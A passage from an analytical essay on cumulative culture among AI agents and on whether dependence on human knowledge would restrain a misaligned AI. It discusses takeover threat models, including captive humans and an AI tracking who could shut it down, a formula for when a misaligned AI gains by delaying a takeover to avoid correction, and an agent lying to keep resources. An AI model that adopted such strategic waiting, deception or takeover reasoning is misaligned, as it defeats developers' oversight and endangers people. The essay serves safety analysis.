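Liu then varied what each agent received. The table shows scores out of 5 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where its chain lost the most.

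| What the agent had to work from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had lived through it, so changing agents did no harm. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Some rules only become clear when an agent compares several lives. If the first agent doesn't realise that a flickering lamp matters, it leaves the lamp out of its note, and the next agent can't connect the lamp with what it sees in its own life. Asking for more careful notes hardly helped, but keeping the full record did. Computers can store such records cheaply, which gives AI agents an advantage over people, who can't hand down their complete experience.

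### Machine work inside AI companies

AI companies already use models' work to build better models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a library of programs that AI has written for a particular task. Gemini models read some of the best programs and propose changes, an automatic test scores the results, and successful versions join the library. One program sped up a calculation used in Gemini's training by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%.

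Here, gains accumulated on a real task, and the test didn't depend on a model's opinion. But people chose the task and supplied the test. The gain was also small. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

A survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in August 2025 gives some idea of how closely people were directing such work. They reported using Claude for about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20%. Models have become far more capable since then, so the delegated share has probably grown. Delegating a task is also different from letting a model decide which tasks are worth doing.

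### Could an AI culture take off suddenly?

Human abilities grew very quickly once culture began to accumulate, and some AI researchers expect a similar leap in AI. Such a leap is called a "sharp left turn" if developers' safety methods fail to keep up with it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison is misleading. In most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of that learning.

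Pope illustrates the effect with a rough calculation. A brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one in 10,000 adds to culture, culture gains more than 100,000 useful updates for each step of genetic evolution. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning, because they already put most of their computing into training one large model. Each new model also uses far more computing than the last. If the increase is fivefold, all earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the new one (1/5 + 1/25 + …), so even reusing their training perfectly would not produce a huge leap.

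Pope still thinks AI could improve rapidly by doing AI research or collecting its own training data, but expects a less abrupt change than the one culture brought to humans.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolution is speculative. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, so animals could pass on knowledge long before human culture existed. Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have come when ideas began to spread to more than one new person on average. Such ideas could then compete and improve across many brains, leading to discoveries such as fire, symbolic communication and trade. If so, nobody knows exactly what started the process, and a similar threshold could exist for AI.

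Animals pass on much less knowledge than humans do through speech, so Pope's explanation could still be largely right. But Kulveit also pointed out that GPT-4 kept nothing from one chat to the next, which resembles how animals lose what they learn in Pope's account. By Pope's reasoning, models could gain a lot from a good way to save and combine what they learn in use.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether AI needs social learning at all. He was responding to a mathematical model by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, in which larger brains need disproportionately more resources. If a brain needs resources equal to the square of the number of things it can learn, one brain that makes 100 discoveries needs 10,000 units. A hundred brains that share their discoveries need far less. Each makes one discovery and has room for two units of skill at copying others, so each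 needs 9 units of resources, or 900 in total.

Shah expected the resources an AI system needs to rise roughly in proportion to its size. A single system that made all 100 discoveries would then need 100 units of resources, and dividing the work among several systems would only add the resources spent on communication. AI systems also need not die, so they have less to hand down. Liu's results fit this argument, since one agent with a full memory beat the chain. But a group can work in parallel and finish sooner, and Zhuang's models gained from checking one another's work. Shah thought the human example made a sudden jump in AI only slightly more plausible.

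Henrich has written about AI mostly as a participant in human culture. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which Henrich co-wrote, argues that machines are changing how culture varies, spreads and gets selected. Recommendation software influences whom people learn from, chatbots teach people, and game-playing programs invent strategies that people copy. On this view, the near future is a mixed culture of people and machines. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich credits large, well-connected populations with faster progress. AI agents could add to such populations, provided they contribute different ideas.

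### What AI agents still lack

A million agents that share one model may not produce many different ideas. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) reports that models' output varies less than human writing and warns that this could stall cumulative culture. Under Henrich's 2004 formula, a million agents whose results vary half as much as people's would gain only as much as about 750 people. Developers can increase variety by mixing models, but competition can remove it again. Pilgrim and colleagues tested a second market in which agents paid for every token they wrote, and in eight of ten runs all the survivors descended from a single founder.

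Agents also need a way to find out when they are wrong. Zhuang's models could check one another because maths problems have clear answers, but in medicine or history, models with similar training may all miss the same error. In *TerraLingua*, one agent tried to keep the south for itself by leaving a false warning that food was scarce there. Another agent could discover the lie only by visiting the area. Checking claims about the real world similarly requires instruments, experiments or reports from people.

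Finally, AI agents need a reason to keep useful knowledge. A hunter who builds a bad kayak may go hungry, but an AI agent usually loses nothing when a good method disappears, and its developers decide what to save. Agents that had to earn money for their own computing would have a stronger reason to keep what worked, but they might not keep what people value. In the market that charged for tokens, wrong answers were not penalized, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

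## Would needing human knowledge restrain a misaligned AI?

Groups of AI agents still rely on people for news, for many corrections and for their goals. If a misaligned AI relied on people in the same way, it might have a reason to leave them alone, much as farmers protect the bees that pollinate their crops. This argument needs four premises:

1. The AI lacks knowledge that its goals require.
2. Living people are the only source of that knowledge, or the cheapest.
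3. Harming or subduing people would cut off the supply.
4. The AI values the lost knowledge more than what it would gain by harming or subduing them.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, and the protection ends as soon as one of them stops being true.

### Partial versions of the argument

Writers who come close to this argument usually make only part of it. An essay in Scientific American predicts that giving AI feedback will be the last human job to survive. Its example is a system that decides how much salt to put in each morsel of food and has to keep learning how individual people respond. This supports the premises that AI lacks some knowledge and that humans are the source of it, but only until computers understand people completely. The essay also assumes an AI that tries to make people healthy and happy. An AI with other goals might want such feedback only to manipulate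 people, or might not want it at all.

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), Stock argues that a superintelligent system would have little reason to get rid of people, because they already work day and night to build power stations, chips and data centres for AI. Stock doubts that AI will doom humanity, but describes how a hostile system could do it. The system would wait about a century while people handed over their factories, transport and food supply. Once it no longer needed their labour, it would switch itself off until most of them had died.

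funnyfranco (2025), in *Living with AGI*, suggests that an AI might keep a few people as caretakers who could repair its machines after a disaster. The essay concedes that the AI could almost certainly build its own backups, and its author calls the argument weak.

### *Limits to Learning*

The essay *Limits to Learning* gives a more general reason to think an AI would lack knowledge it needed. Drawing on Henrich's account of culture, it argues that individual people are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees, and that they seem much smarter because they imitate solutions earlier people found through many attempts, most of which failed. For example, Roman numerals made arithmetic awkward for centuries, yet Europeans got a better system only by copying it from Arabic texts.

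The essay applies the same reasoning to machines. A larger model learns more from the same data, but with diminishing returns, so at some point only new observations help. AlphaGo Zero got practically unlimited data from self-play, but there is no such supply of data about the physical and social world. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so an AI would have to learn how by trying, and its early failures would be easy to notice. *Limits to Learning* argues that even a very intelligent system would have to learn through mistakes how to hide this practice, because hiding it is also an unfamiliar task.

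The essay argues that a group of AI agents could threaten humanity even though a single one could not. If many agents ran part of the economy by themselves, they could develop a separate culture that people couldn't read. The agents would become numerous through copying, and people would gradually lose the ability to live without them, which would give the agents "an excellent bargaining position". The essay therefore recommends dividing power among AI agents, as constitutions divide it among people. The danger it describes involves people's dependence on AI, and it never argues that an AI would spare people to keep learning from them.

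Its claim about single agents is too strong. A takeover would be new as a whole, but many of its parts, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and running companies, have long histories. An AI could read about them and practise some of them in its ordinary work. People have also succeeded at unprecedented things on the first full attempt, as with the first atomic bomb, which worked in July 1945 after years of tests on its components. Combining familiar parts can still go wrong in unexpected ways, so an AI might well make visible mistakes, but these would restrain it only if people recognised them and acted.

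The distinction between one agent and a group is also less clear for software, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model and let them share complete records. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and command more resources, and could have the advantage if they coordinated against humanity.

### Is the existing record enough?

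A misaligned AI could keep using the existing record of human knowledge even if people stopped adding to it, but whether that was enough would depend on its goals. If it wanted to prove theorems, the record might be enough for a very long time. If it wanted to build more computers, it would need skills that few people have written down.

In Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. An AI that removed those workers too early could lose its supply of chips.

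Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. Cotra also says future systems may learn new tasks efficiently enough to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve through trial and error. Lee questions how much money automation would save, since the factories have probably automated most of their routine work already.

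Even on Lee's account, an AI could eventually recover the workers' knowledge. If that took decades, the AI would have a strong reason to be patient, but it would not need the workers forever. Developers are also shortening the delay by paying specialists to recreate their jobs as practice environments for AI.

### News that stops mattering

Much of the news a model misses after training concerns people's decisions, and an AI needs to know about those decisions only while people can enforce them. If it took that power away, it would no longer need to know who had won an election or what a court had decided, so it would lose part of the dependence that was supposed to keep it from taking power.

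The AI would need news about people most before and during a conflict with them, when it would have to know who suspected it, who could shut it down and how governments were likely to respond. But this need would give it no reason to treat people well. Armies also need accurate information about their enemies, and they get it by watching them and intercepting their messages.

Knowledge of nature would still be useful to an AI after a takeover. People might remain the most efficient source of it for a while, and an AI would lose something by harming the scientists who were making discoveries. People's advantage shrinks as automated laboratories take over more of the research.

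An AI could also have goals that concern people directly. For example, if training had left it with a distorted wish for human approval, it might want living people around indefinitely but not necessarily leave them free.

### Would captives be enough?

If an AI needed only human judgements, it could get many from a group as small as InstructGPT's 40 or so raters, and it could keep them under guard. funnyfranco imagines a strictly limited population that the AI keeps comfortable and conditions to want nothing else, because contented people would cause less trouble than prisoners.

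Captives would be a worse source of new ideas than free people. Under Henrich's disputed formula, a small group loses its hardest skills, and a group whose members all live the same way has less variety to select from. Captives would also have reasons to lie, although an AI could question them separately and compare their answers. If the AI wanted to know how free people behave, captivity would change the behavior it was trying to study. The restraint argument is therefore most plausible for an AI that needs the discoveries of a large, varied and free society, and much weaker for one that needs only facts or opinions.

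An AI might not have to capture anyone to get human knowledge, because people already tell chatbots about their work, plans and relationships. Most would probably continue if an AI quietly gained control of armies or governments, so it could take away people's political power without losing the information they provide.

Even if an AI kept people alive for their knowledge, it might not give them good lives. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that cares slightly about people for their own sake. Such an AI might alter people to suit its other preferences, keep them apart so that they couldn't hurt one another, or make them keep the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. The authors regard these as examples, not predictions, and expect that AI would not care about people in the right way at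 all. Their point is stronger for an AI that wanted people only for information, since it would have no reason to give them more than they needed to provide it.

### Waiting for a better chance

The remaining premise compares what an AI would lose with what it would gain. This comparison can change over time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a misaligned AI would have a 60% chance of success if it tried to take control now, and five more years of learning from people would raise that to 90%. Each year, however, its developers might discover its goals and correct them.

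If p₀ is the chance of success now, p_T the chance after T years, and r the yearly risk of correction, the AI does better to wait when

p_T × (1 − r)^T > p₀

With a yearly risk of 5%, the AI has about a 77% chance of reaching the fifth year uncorrected. Its overall chance of success is 0.77 × 0.9, or about 70%, so it does better to wait. With a yearly risk of 10%, the overall chance is only about 53%, so it does better to act now. The break-even risk for a five-year wait is about 7.8%.

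The AI could also choose a shorter wait. The table assumes that its chance of success rises by six percentage points a year.

| Yearly risk of correction | Act now | Wait two years | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 8% | 60% | 61% | 59% |
| 10% | 60% | 58% | 53% |

Dependence protects people somewhat in this example. An AI that already had the knowledge would succeed 90% of the time. Without it, the AI either acts now with a 60% chance of success or waits, which gives the developers time to find the problem. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each year, they have about a 23% chance of finding it within five years. Better monitoring lowers the AI's overall chance of success, but can also cause it to act sooner.

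If a misaligned AI delays conflict because it still needs human knowledge, its motive for conflict stays the same. What it learns during the delay also makes its eventual attempt more likely to succeed, unless the developers use the time better than it does.

In the example, correction and a failed attempt are equally worthless to the AI. If peaceful cooperation would instead reliably give it 75% of what it wanted, a 60% chance of getting everything would be a bad gamble, but a 90% chance would be a good one. Dependence would restrain such an AI permanently only if cooperation stayed worth more than the gamble even after the AI had learned everything it could.

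### Knowledge and labour

An AI could have all the knowledge it needed and still depend on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Another post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, sets three thresholds for each industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough helpers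 by persuasion or force. They would not need to know much, since Cotra and Lee both expect that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces well before robots can do all their work. Needing labour gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but Planned Obsolescence warns that AI could plausibly take control of the world while people still did essential physical work.

### When institutions stop needing people

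Companies and governments also treat people better when they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has done much to keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what people want. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also just by being necessary. If AI replaces their work and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI is hostile and progress is slow.

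Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received about 60% of that output for more than a century. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, which most earn by working. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even reluctant companies may have to follow. People may also stop learning a profession, and employers may stop training them for it, before AI can fully do the job. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might grow richer while losing their say over what the economy produces, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could outbid them.

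Their account of culture comes closest to the restraint argument. A harmful belief has always needed living people to hold it and pass it on, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This loosely limited the damage such beliefs could do. If AI systems can create, spread and preserve ideas without people, that limit goes away.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and this text became training data. Later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, and people did much of the spreading, but the pattern lasted partly because models could reproduce it easily.

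States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil. Rentier states need less from their citizens and often give them less say in government.

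One institution may not be able to fix problems in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax.

Informational dependence is one part of this larger change. Newspapers and specialists lose their influence over an AI company once it finds a substitute for what they know. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a related possibility, that teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than work people do without AI. If those teams were cheaper or more capable, they could still outcompete people working without AI, and more of the economy and culture would drift away from what people value.

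### Who would lose power?

Critics accept parts of this account but dispute its conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely unites to exploit that person. He thinks AI systems in China and America are just as unlikely to unite against humanity, and he expects cheap, widely owned AI to produce lasting checks and balances.

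The main mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is competition, which the point about collusion does not address. Companies that never speak to one another can all replace their staff with AI to stay competitive. Wide ownership would spread the profits, but it would not remove the pressure on each owner to let AI make more decisions.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a more damaging objection. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of companies, land and machines, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide what to buy, including which films and news. Politicians and company directors would also keep their formal powers, and their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of any threat to their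 position. It is therefore more likely that a few people gain enormous power. The essay guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to successfully aligned AI.

The comparison with oil states supports this criticism. Their rulers may not need most citizens, but they remain firmly in charge. Norway also stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that owners may nominally control systems whose decisions are too fast and complex for them to follow. That is a serious problem if the systems' goals are slightly wrong, but much less of one if the systems reliably serve their owners. For most people, though, losing power to a small elite could be nearly as bad as losing it to machines.

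The same essay also tries to make the best case for the opposing view, and reports that this case was more convincing than expected. Suppose about 20 leading AI companies compete, and each gains by giving its systems more freedom to pursue their own goals. People who profit from this come to believe things that justify it, for example that the distant future doesn't matter. Those who insist on truthful, closely controlled AI start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy, even though nobody plans this outcome and no single step looks disastrous.

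Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include many processes that make the danger worse and none that reduce it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank can fail even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could lead to protests, political movements or open conflict long before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it leaves open who would win such a conflict. Workers would have far less influence once employers no longer needed them, because striking would have little effect.

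The timing of resistance therefore matters. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off, yet become too dependent on it to do so. If a hospital or payment network has no other way to operate, shutting down its AI may cause more immediate harm than leaving it on. The paper recommends keeping independent backup systems and human expertise, and testing the return to them before anyone needs it.
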